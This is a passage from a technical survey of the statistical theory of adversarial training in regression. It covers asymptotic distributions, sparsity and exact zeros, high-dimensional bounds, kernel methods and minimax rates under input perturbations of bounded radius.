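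The first sum runs over the inputs whose true coefficient θ*ⱼ is non-zero, and the second over those for which it is zero. H is the matrix of mean products of the inputs, m is the mean absolute noise, and G is a normal vector with mean zero and covariance σ²H, which represents sampling error. This formula is for γ = 1/2. When γ is above 1/2, the penalty drops out and the limit is the same as for the clean estimator. When γ is below 1/2, G drops out and the limit is a fixed vector, because the bias from the perturbation is larger than the sampling error.

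In the one-slope example with η = 1 and 10,000 observations, the cases compare as follows.

| γ | Radius | Squared bias divided by clean variance | Limit of the rescaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | Normal, centred at zero |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.64 | Normal, centred at −0.80 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 69 | The constant −0.80 |

At γ = 1/2, the estimator therefore converges at the same rate as it would without perturbation, but its limiting distribution is different. Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, finds the same threshold when estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it is not specific to regression.

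The theorem requires a fixed number of inputs with finite second moments, none of which is an exact linear combination of the others. The true coefficients must not all be zero, and they must lie inside the bounded set over which the estimator minimises the worst-case loss. The residual at the true coefficients must be non-zero with probability one. This excludes noise-free data, for which the example above shows no bias at small radii.

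Simulations in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* used radii of order n^(−1/2). With ten independent inputs, five with coefficient 3 and five with coefficient 0, the squared prediction error on the sample fell as 1/n. It fell more slowly, as n^(−1/2), with only two inputs that were correlated strongly enough to violate the paper's condition for the 1/n rate.

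### Exact zeros

Under ℓ∞ perturbation, the estimator can set a coefficient to exactly zero. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the limit for γ = 1/2 splits into separate problems, one for each coefficient. If the true coefficient is non-zero, the rescaled error is Gⱼ − ηm·sign(θ*ⱼ), a normal variable shifted towards zero by ηm. If the true coefficient is zero, the rescaled error is

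sign(Gⱼ) · max(|Gⱼ| − ηm, 0),

which equals zero whenever the sampling error Gⱼ is no larger than ηm. This happens because |uⱼ| has a kink at zero, and a small push from the data is not enough to overcome it.

With normal noise, m is 0.798σ, and the chance of an exact zero depends only on η. The next table gives this chance and the limit's mean squared errors divided by the clean estimator's.

| η | Chance that a true zero is estimated as zero | Relative error, true zero | Relative error, non-zero coefficient |
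|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.04 | 3.55 |

Worst-case training can thus estimate f* better than clean training when many coefficients are zero. With three non-zero coefficients, seven zeros and η = 1, its total squared error in the limit is 6.5σ²/n, compared with 10σ²/n for the clean estimator. But the chance that it estimates all seven zero coefficients as exactly zero is only about 2%. Xie and Huo prove more generally that at γ = 1/2 the probability of selecting exactly the right inputs stays below one, however large the sample.

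An ℓₚ norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity does not have this property, because its dual norm is smooth at any non-zero vector of coefficients, even if some of them are zero. The limit at γ = 1/2 is then a normal distribution with a shifted centre, which gives no probability to any single value. This requires θ* to be non-zero, because even the Euclidean norm has a kink when every coefficient is zero.

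Exact zeros can occur when γ is below 1/2, although Xie and Huo conclude that only γ = 1/2 produces them. For γ above 1/2, their conclusion follows from the limit, which is normal. For γ below 1/2, they argue that the limit is a fixed vector and so can't have positive probability at zero, but a fixed value may itself be zero. With uncorrelated inputs and symmetric noise, their limit formula gives uⱼ = 0 for every coefficient whose true value is zero. The threshold for setting a coefficient to zero is then of order n^(−γ), much larger than the sampling error, so the estimator sets these coefficients to zero with probability approaching one. However, the non-zero coefficients have a bias of order n^(−γ), so only γ = 1/2 gives both exact zeros and the clean rate.

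### A perturbation set for each coefficient

Xie and Huo propose a two-step estimator to find the zero coefficients without biasing the others. They first compute the clean estimate θ̃, then minimise the worst-case loss, letting each input j move by at most r/|θ̃ⱼ|. This replaces the penalty r Σ|θⱼ| with r Σ|θⱼ|/|θ̃ⱼ|.

If the true coefficient is zero, θ̃ⱼ is of order n^(−1/2), so the adversary may move that input by about r√n. The resulting threshold is of order n^(1/2−γ), which exceeds the sampling error when γ < 1. If the true coefficient is non-zero, θ̃ⱼ approaches it and the bias stays of order r, which is negligible when γ > 1/2. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the two-step estimator therefore selects the right inputs with probability approaching one and has no bias in the limit. With uncorrelated standard normal inputs, its total variance is σ²k/n, where k is the number of non-zero coefficients,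 compared with σ²d/n for the clean estimator.

At γ = 1/2, the bias returns. Under normal noise, the rescaled error of a non-zero coefficient is then centred at −ησ√(2/π)/θ*ⱼ, so the bias is larger for smaller coefficients. These limits also assume that θ* stays fixed as n grows. In a finite sample, the estimator can set a small non-zero coefficient, of order n^(−1/2), to zero along with the true zeros. The second step is better seen as a method for estimating f* than as a defence, because its perturbation set depends on the estimated coefficients, not on what an attacker could do.

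Xie and Huo tested these estimators on ten independent standard normal inputs with true coefficients 1, 0.8, −0.4 and seven zeros, and noise of variance 0.01. All runs used η = 1. The table shows the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

| Estimator | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, γ = 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.460 | 0.242 |
| Worst-case, γ = 1/2 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
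| Worst-case, γ = 1 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| Two-step, γ = 2/3 | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The theorem predicts that this tenfold increase in n reduces the error by a factor of 2.2 for γ = 1/3 and 3.2 for γ = 1. The observed factors are 2.3 and 2.9. The sizes of the errors fit less well. With γ = 1 the estimator is practically the clean one, whose error in this design should be about 0.01 at n = 1,000, a third of the reported value. The limit also predicts that γ = 1/2 beats γ = 1 when seven of the ten coefficients are zero, but in the simulation γ = 1/2 does worse at every sample size. The simulation therefore supports the rates better than the constants, perhaps because the optimiser stopped short of the minimum or the data were noisier than stated.

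In logistic regression, where the true coefficients were 0.3, 0.1 and eight zeros, the ranking was reversed. γ = 1/2 had a lower error than γ = 1 at every sample size, with 0.032 against 0.082 at n = 10,000. Shrinkage does little harm here because the non-zero coefficients are small. The two-step estimator reached 0.014. On California house prices, the two-step estimator had the lowest test error with 1,500 training observations, at 0.321 against 0.323 for γ = 1. With 100 observations, its error rose to 0.638, probably because the first-step estimates were too noisy to serve as weights. The other three estimators had errors below 0.39.

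### Estimating the adversarially best coefficients

At a fixed radius, the coefficients with the smallest adversarial risk are a target in their own right, and one can ask how fast any estimator can approach them. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, answer this for ℓ₂ perturbation and normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ. They mainly use the adversarial risk against f*(X), which equals

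‖θ − θ*‖_Σ² + 2r√(2/π) ‖θ − θ*‖_Σ ‖θ‖ + r²‖θ‖²,

where ‖v‖_Σ² is the mean square of v·X. With one standard normal input, this is the noise-free formula from the slope example, since an adversary who doesn't know the noise can't exploit it.

Let θ_r be the minimiser of this risk. It equals θ* up to a first threshold, is zero beyond a second, and between them has the form of a ridge regression solution,

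θ_r = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ*,

where λ depends on r, Σ and θ*. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the thresholds are again about 0.80 and 1.25, and at r = 1 every coefficient is half its true value. Xing and colleagues note that the risk against Y has similar properties when the noise is normal. The first threshold disappears, however: in the slope example with noise, the best slope is already below 1 at r = 0.1.

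If the true coefficient vector has length at most M, no estimator can guarantee a mean squared distance to θ_r smaller than order

max(dσ²/n, dM²/n)

over all such vectors, covariance matrices with bounded eigenvalues, and radii. The part with σ² is the usual cost of noise. The part with M² remains even when there is no noise, a case in which clean least squares recovers θ* exactly from d observations. It arises because θ_r depends on Σ, which the estimator must learn from the inputs. At radii below the first threshold θ_r is just θ*, so this extra cost applies only to larger perturbations.

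A two-stage estimator attains the bound when d log n is small relative to n. It computes ordinary least squares and the sample covariance matrix, then puts both into the ridge formula with a matching estimate of λ. This estimator is not the worst-case minimiser, and the result does not show that the minimiser attains the same bound. Because Σ depends only on the inputs, n₁ additional observations without a Y value reduce the second part to dM²/(n + n₁) but leave the first unchanged.

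This adversarial risk can converge more slowly than the clean rate even when the coefficients are estimated at the clean rate. Below the first threshold, the risk has a kink at θ*, so a small error ε in the coefficients raises it by order rε, but raises the ordinary risk by only order ε². With one input and r = 0.1, estimating a slope of 1.01 instead of 1 adds 0.0001 to the ordinary risk and 0.0019 to the adversarial risk. No estimator can guarantee an error in θ* below order n^(−1/2), so the excess adversarial risk against f*(X) is at best of order r·n^(−1/2) + 1/n at these radii. At a fixed radius it therefore falls more slowly than the clean excess risk, and the two have the same order only when r is at most of order n^(−1/2). For the risk against Y, noise smooths out the kink, so the fast rate of 1/n is available even at a fixed radius.

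The extra risk can be large in moderate samples. Xing and colleagues simulated a regression with 50 coefficients, 300 observations, noise of variance 1 and r = 0.5, and gave the estimator the true Σ. The smallest possible adversarial risk was 0.25, but the two-stage estimator based on least squares averaged 0.85. The ordinary excess risk of least squares in this design is about 0.2.

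## Linear regression with more coefficients than observations

When a linear model has more coefficients than observations, least squares has no unique answer. If the observed inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit all n outputs exactly, each with an average loss of zero. An exact fit reproduces the noise along with the signal. Since θ̂·Xᵢ = Yᵢ = θ*·Xᵢ + ξᵢ at every observation, its prediction error at the observed inputs is

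(1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂·Xᵢ − θ*·Xᵢ)² = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ²,

which tends to the noise variance σ² and not to zero. The clean estimator therefore fails to converge in this sense, whichever solution one picks. The worst-case minimiser can converge, because its penalty on the dual norm rules out most of these solutions and, at a suitable radius, stops it from fitting the noise.

### When the worst-case minimiser fits the sample exactly

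For an exact fit the residuals are zero, so the average worst-case loss is r²‖θ‖_*². The best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm, known as the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it minimises the worst-case loss over all coefficient vectors exactly when r is positive and

r ≤ 1/(n‖α̂‖∞).

Here α̂ is the list of n numbers that maximises Σ αᵢYᵢ subject to ‖Σ αᵢXᵢ‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the perturbation norm, and ‖α̂‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of α̂.

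The entry α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible dual norm, N, changes with Yᵢ, so a fit that misses Yᵢ by a small amount u can reduce N by |α̂ᵢ|u. The miss adds about 2rNu/n to the average loss, because the adversary can enlarge the new residual. The smaller norm lowers the average loss by about 2r²N|α̂ᵢ|u. Missing an observation therefore reduces the loss overall only if r|α̂ᵢ| is greater than 1/n, and no observation meets this condition up to the threshold.

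The lasso and ridge regression approach an exact fit only as their penalties go to zero, whereas worst-case training fits the data exactly over an interval of radii and can lose that fit abruptly as the radius grows. Take a single observation with Y = 1 and an input X of Euclidean length 1, under ℓ₂ perturbations of radius r. The solution has the form θ = cX, and its loss is the square of |1 − c| + rc. Between c = 0 and c = 1, |1 − c| + rc is linear in c with slope r − 1, so the minimiser jumps from an exact fit (c = 1) to the zero vector (c = 0) as r passes 1. In simulations with 60 observations and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the threshold they had computed.

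At the other end, the solution is the zero vector once r reaches ‖Σ XᵢYᵢ‖ / Σ|Yᵢ|, the threshold given in the previous section. A radius that filters out noise but keeps some signal has to lie between these two values.

### The lasso and the square-root lasso

Under ℓ∞ perturbation, worst-case training shares its ℓ₁ penalty with the lasso, which minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖θ‖₁, and with the square-root lasso, which minimises the square root of the mean squared residual plus λ‖θ‖₁. Both set many coefficients to exactly zero. Squaring the square-root lasso's objective leaves its minimiser unchanged and gives

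(mean squared residual) + 2λ‖θ‖₁ · (root mean squared residual) + λ²‖θ‖₁².

The worst-case loss has the same form, with r in place of λ and the mean absolute residual in place of the root mean square residual. For normally distributed residuals, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8 times the root mean square.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* places worst-case training and the square-root lasso in one family, in which an adversary divides a budget among the observations. If each shift may be at most r, the result is worst-case training. If only the mean squared shift is limited, to r², the adversary moves each observation in proportion to its residual, and the result is the square-root lasso.

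Worst-case training can also match the lasso exactly. If the inputs have mean zero and every residual is positive, the mean absolute residual equals the mean output whatever θ is. The penalty then depends only on ‖θ‖₁, so for each r there is a λ at which the lasso has the same solution. Ribeiro and colleagues use this argument for positive outputs and small coefficients, and it accounts for part of the near-identical paths on the diabetes data.

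### A radius that does not depend on the noise level

With many inputs, some will correlate with the noise by chance. The lasso's λ has to be large enough to offset the largest of these correlations, max_j |(1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢⱼξᵢ|, which is proportional to the noise level σ. A good λ therefore depends on σ, which is usually unknown. In worst-case training, the penalty multiplies r by the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise, so r can be chosen without knowing σ.

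Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound for every radius above

3 · max_j |Σᵢ Xᵢⱼξᵢ| / Σᵢ|ξᵢ|.

If the noise is ten times larger, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and the ratio stays the same. Above this radius, the prediction error at the observed inputs is at most

8r‖θ*‖₁ ( mean|ξᵢ| + 10r‖θ*‖₁ ).

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* lowers the factor 3 to 2 and the bound to 6r‖θ*‖₁ · mean|ξᵢ| + 2r²‖θ*‖₁². Its proof starts from the worst-case basic inequality, in which the noise term is at most

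(2/n) · max_j |Σᵢ Xᵢⱼξᵢ| · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖₁.

Under the condition on r, the noise term is at most r · mean|ξᵢ| · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖₁, and a separate lemma bounds ‖θ̂‖₁ in terms of ‖θ*‖₁. The noise term is therefore at most of the same order as the penalty at the true coefficients θ*.

To compute the radius, suppose that each input has a mean square of 1 and the noise is normal. Each average (1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢⱼξᵢ has standard deviation σ/√n, and the largest of d such averages is about σ√(2 log d / n). The mean absolute noise is about 0.798σ. Dividing one by the other removes σ and leaves

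√(2 log d / n) / 0.798.

For n = 400 and d = 10,000 this is 0.27, so the two theorems require radii of about 0.81 and 0.54.

These radii are large for inputs with standard deviation 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, five true coefficients equal 1, the rest are zero and σ = 1. The solution is then the zero vector once r reaches about 0.6, so a radius of 0.81 sets even the five nonzero coefficients to zero. At r = 0.54 the sharper bound is about 27, while predicting zero everywhere has an error of 5. With the same d, the bound falls below 5 only after about 4,700 observations.

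The theorems are more useful for the convergence rate. With r of order √(log d / n), the error is at most of order σ‖θ*‖₁√(log d / n). This bound goes to zero even if d grows much faster than n, provided ‖θ*‖₁ stays bounded and log d grows more slowly than n.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the factor 3 too conservative in practice and used 0.5, which would give r = 0.13 in the example. Since the ratio does not depend on σ, they could calculate it from artificial normal noise. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, this choice of r performed about as well as a lasso with a cross-validated penalty.

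### Faster rates with few non-zero coefficients

The rate of n^(−1/2) comes from a bound of order r on the squared error. The cancellation argument that improved this bound to order r² for a fixed number of coefficients fails when d > n, because the prediction error no longer bounds the error in the coefficients.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, recover the faster rate by assuming that at most s true coefficients are non-zero. They also assume the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires a positive number γ such that

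(1/n) Σᵢ (v·Xᵢ)² ≥ γ²‖v‖₂²

for every v concentrated on a few inputs. Here "concentrated" means that, for some set of at most s inputs, the entries of v outside the set add up in absolute value to at most three times those inside it. The ℓ₁ penalty pushes the error θ̂ − θ* towards this shape. Two identical inputs violate the condition, because the vector with 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere changes no prediction.

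If r is at least 2 · max_j |Σᵢ Xᵢⱼξᵢ| / Σᵢ|ξᵢ|, the prediction error at the observed inputs is at most

6r²s · max{ 9(mean|ξᵢ|)²/γ², 164‖θ*‖₂² }.

Xie and Huo set r to about 5.5√(log d / n), which gives an error of order s log d / n. No estimator can guarantee a rate better by more than a logarithmic factor over all vectors with s non-zero coefficients. In the example with five non-zero coefficients, s log d / n is 0.12, ignoring constants, while an exact fit has an error of about 1.

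The constants again matter at this sample size, since the prescribed radius is 0.83, at which the estimate would be the zero vector. The second term in the maximum also stays positive as the noise vanishes, whereas the usual lasso bound is proportional to σ². So the theorem establishes the optimal rate in n, s and d, but not the right dependence on the noise.

Xie and Huo ran simulations with 500 inputs, eight of which had non-zero coefficients. The noise had standard deviation 0.1, and the radii were of order n^(−1/2). As n rose from 50 to 400, the error fell roughly as 1/n.

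They also study inputs that fall into known groups, such as genes that act together. The adversary may then shift every group at once, within a limit on the Euclidean length of the shift in each. The dual norm is a weighted sum of the Euclidean lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, and it tends to remove whole groups. If the non-zero coefficients lie in g of L groups, and those g groups contain k inputs in total, the error is of order

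(k + g log L)/n.

The simulation had 125 groups of four, and the eight non-zero coefficients filled two of them. The group formula gives 17.7/n, while s log d / n gives 49.7/n, and the group version had the lower error. If the eight non-zero coefficients were spread over eight groups, the group formula would give 70.6/n, so grouping helps only when the non-zero coefficients are concentrated in a few groups.

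*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the worst-case loss outside regression, to find a few inputs that account for most of the variation in a dataset. One step of its algorithm solves separate worst-case regressions, and the threshold for a zero solution still applies.

### Training under one norm and testing under another

For a linear function, shifting each test input by at most r in a given norm raises the square root of the risk by at most r times the dual norm of the coefficients. Training under ℓ₂ perturbation keeps the coefficients' ℓ₂ norm small, but the effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation depends on their ℓ₁ norm, which can be √d times as large.

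With d = 10,000, a vector whose coefficients all equal 0.01 has Euclidean length 1 and ℓ₁ norm 100. A vector with a single nonzero coefficient of 1 has both norms equal to 1. Training under ℓ₂ penalises the two vectors equally, but moving every input coordinate by 0.01 can change the first vector's prediction by 1 and the second's by only 0.01.

Ribeiro and colleagues' bound for the minimum Euclidean norm interpolator is therefore √d times larger for ℓ∞ shifts than for ℓ₂ shifts. The factor √d is a worst case, but coefficient vectors with many entries of similar size come close to it. For normally distributed coefficients, the ℓ₁ norm is about 0.8√d times the ℓ₂ norm. Adding input variables can thus make this interpolator more robust to ℓ₂ shifts and less robust to ℓ∞ shifts.

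The opposite mismatch is harmless when the two balls have the same radius. The ℓ₂ ball then lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so the worst-case loss under ℓ∞ is at least as large as the worst-case loss under ℓ₂.

### Exact risks when n and d grow together

The bounds so far apply to the observed inputs and contain large constants. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculate the exact limit of the risk on new inputs as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They assume ℓ₂ perturbation and independent standard normal inputs. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes lets them replace the n × d matrix of inputs with two random vectors. This reduces the problem to finding five numbers, which determine the length of θ̂ and its distance from θ*, and hence its ordinary and adversarial risk. The results of gradient descent with 1,000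 coefficients closely matched the predictions.

In their example, the signal and the noise have equal variance. When n is smaller than d, ordinary risk falls as r rises from zero, so training against an adversary improves predictions on clean data. The improvement shrinks once n is well above d. At n = 10d, ordinary risk is almost flat at r = 0 and soon starts to rise with r.

The reason is how much any form of shrinkage can reduce the excess risk. With signal and noise variances of 1, standard formulas for this design give an excess risk of 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

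| n/d | Least squares (minimum-norm if n < d) | Ridge regression with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the true coefficients are normally distributed, the ridge regression in the last column has the lowest possible average risk. At n = 10d, worst-case training can therefore lower the risk by almost nothing, and its bias soon outweighs that improvement. At n = d/2, least squares does worse than predicting zero, so even rough shrinkage helps.

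This changes the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk. With unlimited data, the best compromises between the two are shrunken copies of θ*, and among these a lower adversarial risk always means a higher ordinary risk. With few observations, a small increase in r reduces both the ordinary risk and the length of θ̂, so it also reduces the adversarial risk, which increases with both. The two risks conflict only beyond the radius that minimises ordinary risk. As n/d grows, the risks attainable by varying the training radius approach the best possible trade-off.

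For least squares, ordinary risk peaks at d = n, where the model can first fit every observation, and then falls again as d/n grows, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues find that a larger perturbation radius r moves this peak to a larger d/n. This agrees with the simulations of Ribeiro and colleagues with normal inputs, where the interpolation threshold grew with d/n, so an exact fit at a larger radius requires more coefficients per observation.

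In a linear model, adding coefficients also adds inputs. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, vary the number of coefficients separately from the number of inputs by fitting a weighted sum of N random features. Each feature projects the input on a random direction, sets negative values to zero and subtracts a constant. Training adjusts only the weights. The true function is linear, and its coefficient vector has Euclidean norm 1.

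Without an adversary, the risk is lowest when N is infinitely large relative to n. With n = 3d, no noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite N above n, and adding features beyond that point increases it. At radii of 1 or more, the worst-case minimiser has a higher adversarial risk than always predicting zero, for any number of features.

This last result partly reflects how strong the adversary is. With noise variance 0.5, no linear predictor beats the zero function once r exceeds about 1.02, so at r = 1 even the best one hardly improves on it. But the estimator could have returned the zero function, and it returned other weights because they had a lower worst-case loss on the sample. So when N, n and d are of similar size, a low worst-case training loss does not guarantee a low adversarial risk.

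*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) extends the exact analysis to stochastic gradient descent that updates the coefficients after each new observation. For squared loss and inputs from a single normal distribution, if the procedure converges, its limit solves a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the learning rate. No constant learning rate guarantees that the coefficients move steadily towards the minimiser of the adversarial risk, although such a rate exists for clean least squares without noise.

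### Kernel regression with perturbed features

A kernel method can have infinitely many coefficients. It maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x) and fits a function f that is linear in those features. Since φ is usually non-linear, there is no general formula for the worst input shift. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary move the feature vector itself by up to r. The worst-case loss is then

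(|Y − f(X)| + r‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm that belongs to the kernel. This is an upper bound on the loss over all input shifts that move the features by at most r. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius of 0.1 covers every input shift of Euclidean length up to 0.07. They compute the minimiser through repeated kernel ridge regressions, adapting the approach of Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

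Here too, r can be chosen without knowing the noise level σ. For common kernels and r proportional to n^(−1/2), the prediction error at the observed inputs is at most of order σ‖f*‖/√n. Kernel ridge regression, which adds λ‖f‖² to the mean squared residual, has the same bound if λ is proportional to σ/‖f*‖. If λ is set without knowing that ratio, the bound is of order (σ² + ‖f*‖²)/√n. With σ = 0.1 and ‖f*‖ = 1, the two bounds are 0.1/√n and 1.01/√n, ignoring constants.

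A test on the Abalone dataset compared the methods under attacks on the inputs. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ₂ shifts up to 0.1 | ℓ∞ shifts up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
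| Perturbed features, r proportional to n^(−1/2) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed features, r = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Perturbed inputs, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The shrinking radius improved robustness without reducing accuracy on clean data. The fixed radius of 0.1 gave more protection against ℓ∞ attacks but reduced clean accuracy by a third. Training on perturbed inputs did little better than ridge regression, even under the type of attack it was designed for. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise.

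## Smooth regression functions: the best rate any estimator can reach

For flexible function classes, the worst-case minimiser has no simple formula, and a rate proved for it is hard to judge unless we know the best rate any estimator can achieve against the same adversary. For regression functions of smoothness β, that best rate is the minimax rate for unperturbed inputs plus a term for how much f* can vary over a distance r. Several estimators achieve this rate without minimising a worst-case loss.

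### The minimax rate under perturbation

For a finite q ≥ 1, the adversarial L_q risk of an estimator f̂ is the expected value of max |f̂(x′) − f*(X)|^q over the perturbation set around a new input X. With q = 2 it is the adversarial risk against f*(X) from the first section. Peng and Yang prove that the smallest risk an estimator can guarantee over all functions of smoothness β is of order

r^(q·min(1,β)) + n^(−qβ/(2β+d)).

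The sup-norm version takes the largest value of |f̂(x′) − f*(x)| over all inputs x as well as all shifts, and its minimax rate is

r^min(1,β) + (n/log n)^(−β/(2β+d)).

The term in n is Stone's clean rate. The term in r is the largest change in f* over a distance r, raised to the power q. For β below 1, that change can be of order r^β. For β ≥ 1, the slope is bounded, so the change is at most of order r, and more smoothness does not improve this bound.

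The theorem assumes that the inputs fill the unit cube and have a density bounded above and away from zero, so that no region lacks observations. The noise has mean zero at every input and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A fixed constant bounds f* and its derivatives, and d stays fixed as n grows.

The conditions on the perturbation sets are mild. Each set contains the original input and lies within the cube, and r is the largest Euclidean distance the adversary can move any input. The lower bound also requires a single direction in which the adversary can move every input continuously by some fixed fraction of r, except where the edge of the cube prevents it. The sets need not be convex. Every ℓₚ ball meets these conditions, as does a line segment that lets the adversary change only one input variable.

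### The critical radius

The two terms are equal at the critical radius

r = n^(−max(1,β)/(2β+d)).

Below it, the adversary does not change the order of the minimax risk. The table gives values for d = 2 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Smoothness β | Clean squared error | Critical radius | Adversarial squared error at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
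| 2 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.012 |

The critical radius is largest at β = 1. For β up to 1, it equals n^(−1/(2β+d)), which is also the best window width for a local average. Such an estimator already has some error from treating f* as constant within the window, and a shift smaller than the window adds no more than that. A smoother f* allows a wider window, so larger shifts can be tolerated. Near the critical radius, r^β decreases faster than the clean rate as β grows, so the adversary needs a larger r. Peng and Yang instead explain the rise by saying that r^β decreases more slowly than the clean rate.

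Above β = 1, a local polynomial can fit the slope of f*, so the estimation error keeps falling as β grows, while the adversary still gains the slope times r. With β = 2, the best window has width 0.215 and the estimation error is about 0.215² = 0.046, so an input shift of 0.046 is enough to match it. As β tends to infinity, the critical radius approaches n^(−1/2), the threshold for linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients.

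A large critical radius can be a sign of an inaccurate estimator. With β = 1, going from two inputs to ten raises the critical radius from 0.1 to 0.46, but only because the clean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.22. With two inputs, increasing the sample to a million observations lowers the critical radius to 0.03, because the estimator is more accurate and the adversary's contribution becomes noticeable at a smaller radius.

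### Why no estimator can do better

Adversarial risk is never below clean risk, so Stone's lower bound gives the term in n. The term in r would remain even if f* were known, because the adversary can move inputs with different correct values to the same point, where the estimator must give a single prediction.

To turn this into a bound, Peng and Yang construct a function f₀ that is hard to predict robustly. For β up to 1, f₀ is a wave along one axis with period 8r. In each period it stays flat for 2r, rises by order r^β over the next 2r, stays at the top for 2r and falls back over the last 2r. For β above 1, f₀ is a single smooth ramp across the cube with a flat stretch at each end.

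The adversarial error of any estimate f̂ of f₀ is at least its clean error and, by the identity behind the worst-case inequality, at least the half-spread of f̂. If f̂ is far from f₀ on average, its clean error is of order r^min(1,β). If f̂ is close to f₀, it rises and falls with f₀, so it varies by that order within many perturbation sets and its half-spread is large. Because f₀ has flat stretches, differing from f₀ at just a few points does not prevent this. When the term in r is larger, Peng and Yang apply this argument to a family of functions that differ from f₀ by small bumps and cannot be reliably told apart from n observations. When the term in n is larger, the clean lower bound is enough.

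### Controlling the largest local error

For the upper bound, split the error at a shifted input x′ into two parts:

|f̂(x′) − f*(X)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f*(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(X)|.

The second part doesn't involve the estimator and is at most of order r^min(1,β). The maximum of the first part over the perturbation set is the local sup-norm error, which is the largest estimation error at any input the adversary can choose. An estimator attains the minimax rate if this error is small enough on average.

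A good clean L₂ rate does not guarantee that. Peng and Yang's example in the first section showed this with errors at isolated points, but even a continuous estimate can fail. Take f* = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.01. Let f̂ be zero except for 50 triangular spikes of height 1, each one millionth wide, with centres 0.02 apart. Its mean squared error is only 0.000017, but its adversarial risk is 1 because every input is within 0.01 of the top of a spike. Estimators that fit noisy observations exactly are prone to such spikes, and Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that exact fitting adds a term to the minimax rate.

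The estimator in Peng and Yang's proof is a piecewise local polynomial. It divides the cube into cells of side about h. Around the centre of each cell it fits a polynomial by weighted least squares to the observations within distance h, and it uses that polynomial for every input in the cell. If the observations near a centre barely determine the polynomial, a small ridge term stabilises the fit. Within a cell the estimate has only a few coefficients, so bounding them bounds the error everywhere in the cell. The expected squared local sup-norm error is then at most of order

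h^(2β) + log(1 + r/h)/(n·h^d).

The first term is the squared bias, and the second comes from the noise. The logarithm appears because a perturbation set can touch up to about (2r/h + 2)^d cells, and the adversary picks the one with the largest error. Peng and Yang set h to the larger of r and n^(−1/(2β+d)), so the set touches a bounded number of cells and the logarithm is at most a constant.

The clean window h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) attains the same rate at every radius by the paper's own bound, although the paper describes the adjusted window as crucial for robustness. With this h, the noise term is h^(2β)·log(1 + r/h). When r is below h, this is at most h^(2β)·log 2. When r is above h, it is at most a constant times r^(2·min(1,β)), which the variation of f* contributes anyway. For example, with β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, h is 0.1. At r = 0.3 the noise term is 0.014, compared with r² = 0.09.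 Widening the window can improve constants, but an estimator that ignores the adversary already has the best possible rate, provided it controls its local sup-norm error.

This also helps explain why adaptation is possible. The adaptive version of the estimator does not require β or r. At each input, it chooses a window from the data by Lepski's method, a standard rule that selects the widest window whose fit agrees with the fits from all narrower windows, up to differences that noise could explain. The estimator attains the minimax sup-norm rate exactly. For finite q, its rate has n/log n in place of n, which raises the clean part of the squared error from 0.01 to 0.03 in the example with β = 1. Whether any adaptive estimator can avoid this log factor is an open question. Without an adversary, an adaptive estimator can avoid it for the average squared error, but not for the error at a single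 point.

### The ideal adversarial regression function

Suppose that f* is known and the aim is to minimise the sup-norm adversarial loss. The prediction at x′ has to serve every input x that the adversary could have moved there. The best single number is halfway between the largest and smallest correct values:

f°(x′) = ½ ( max f*(x) + min f*(x) ),

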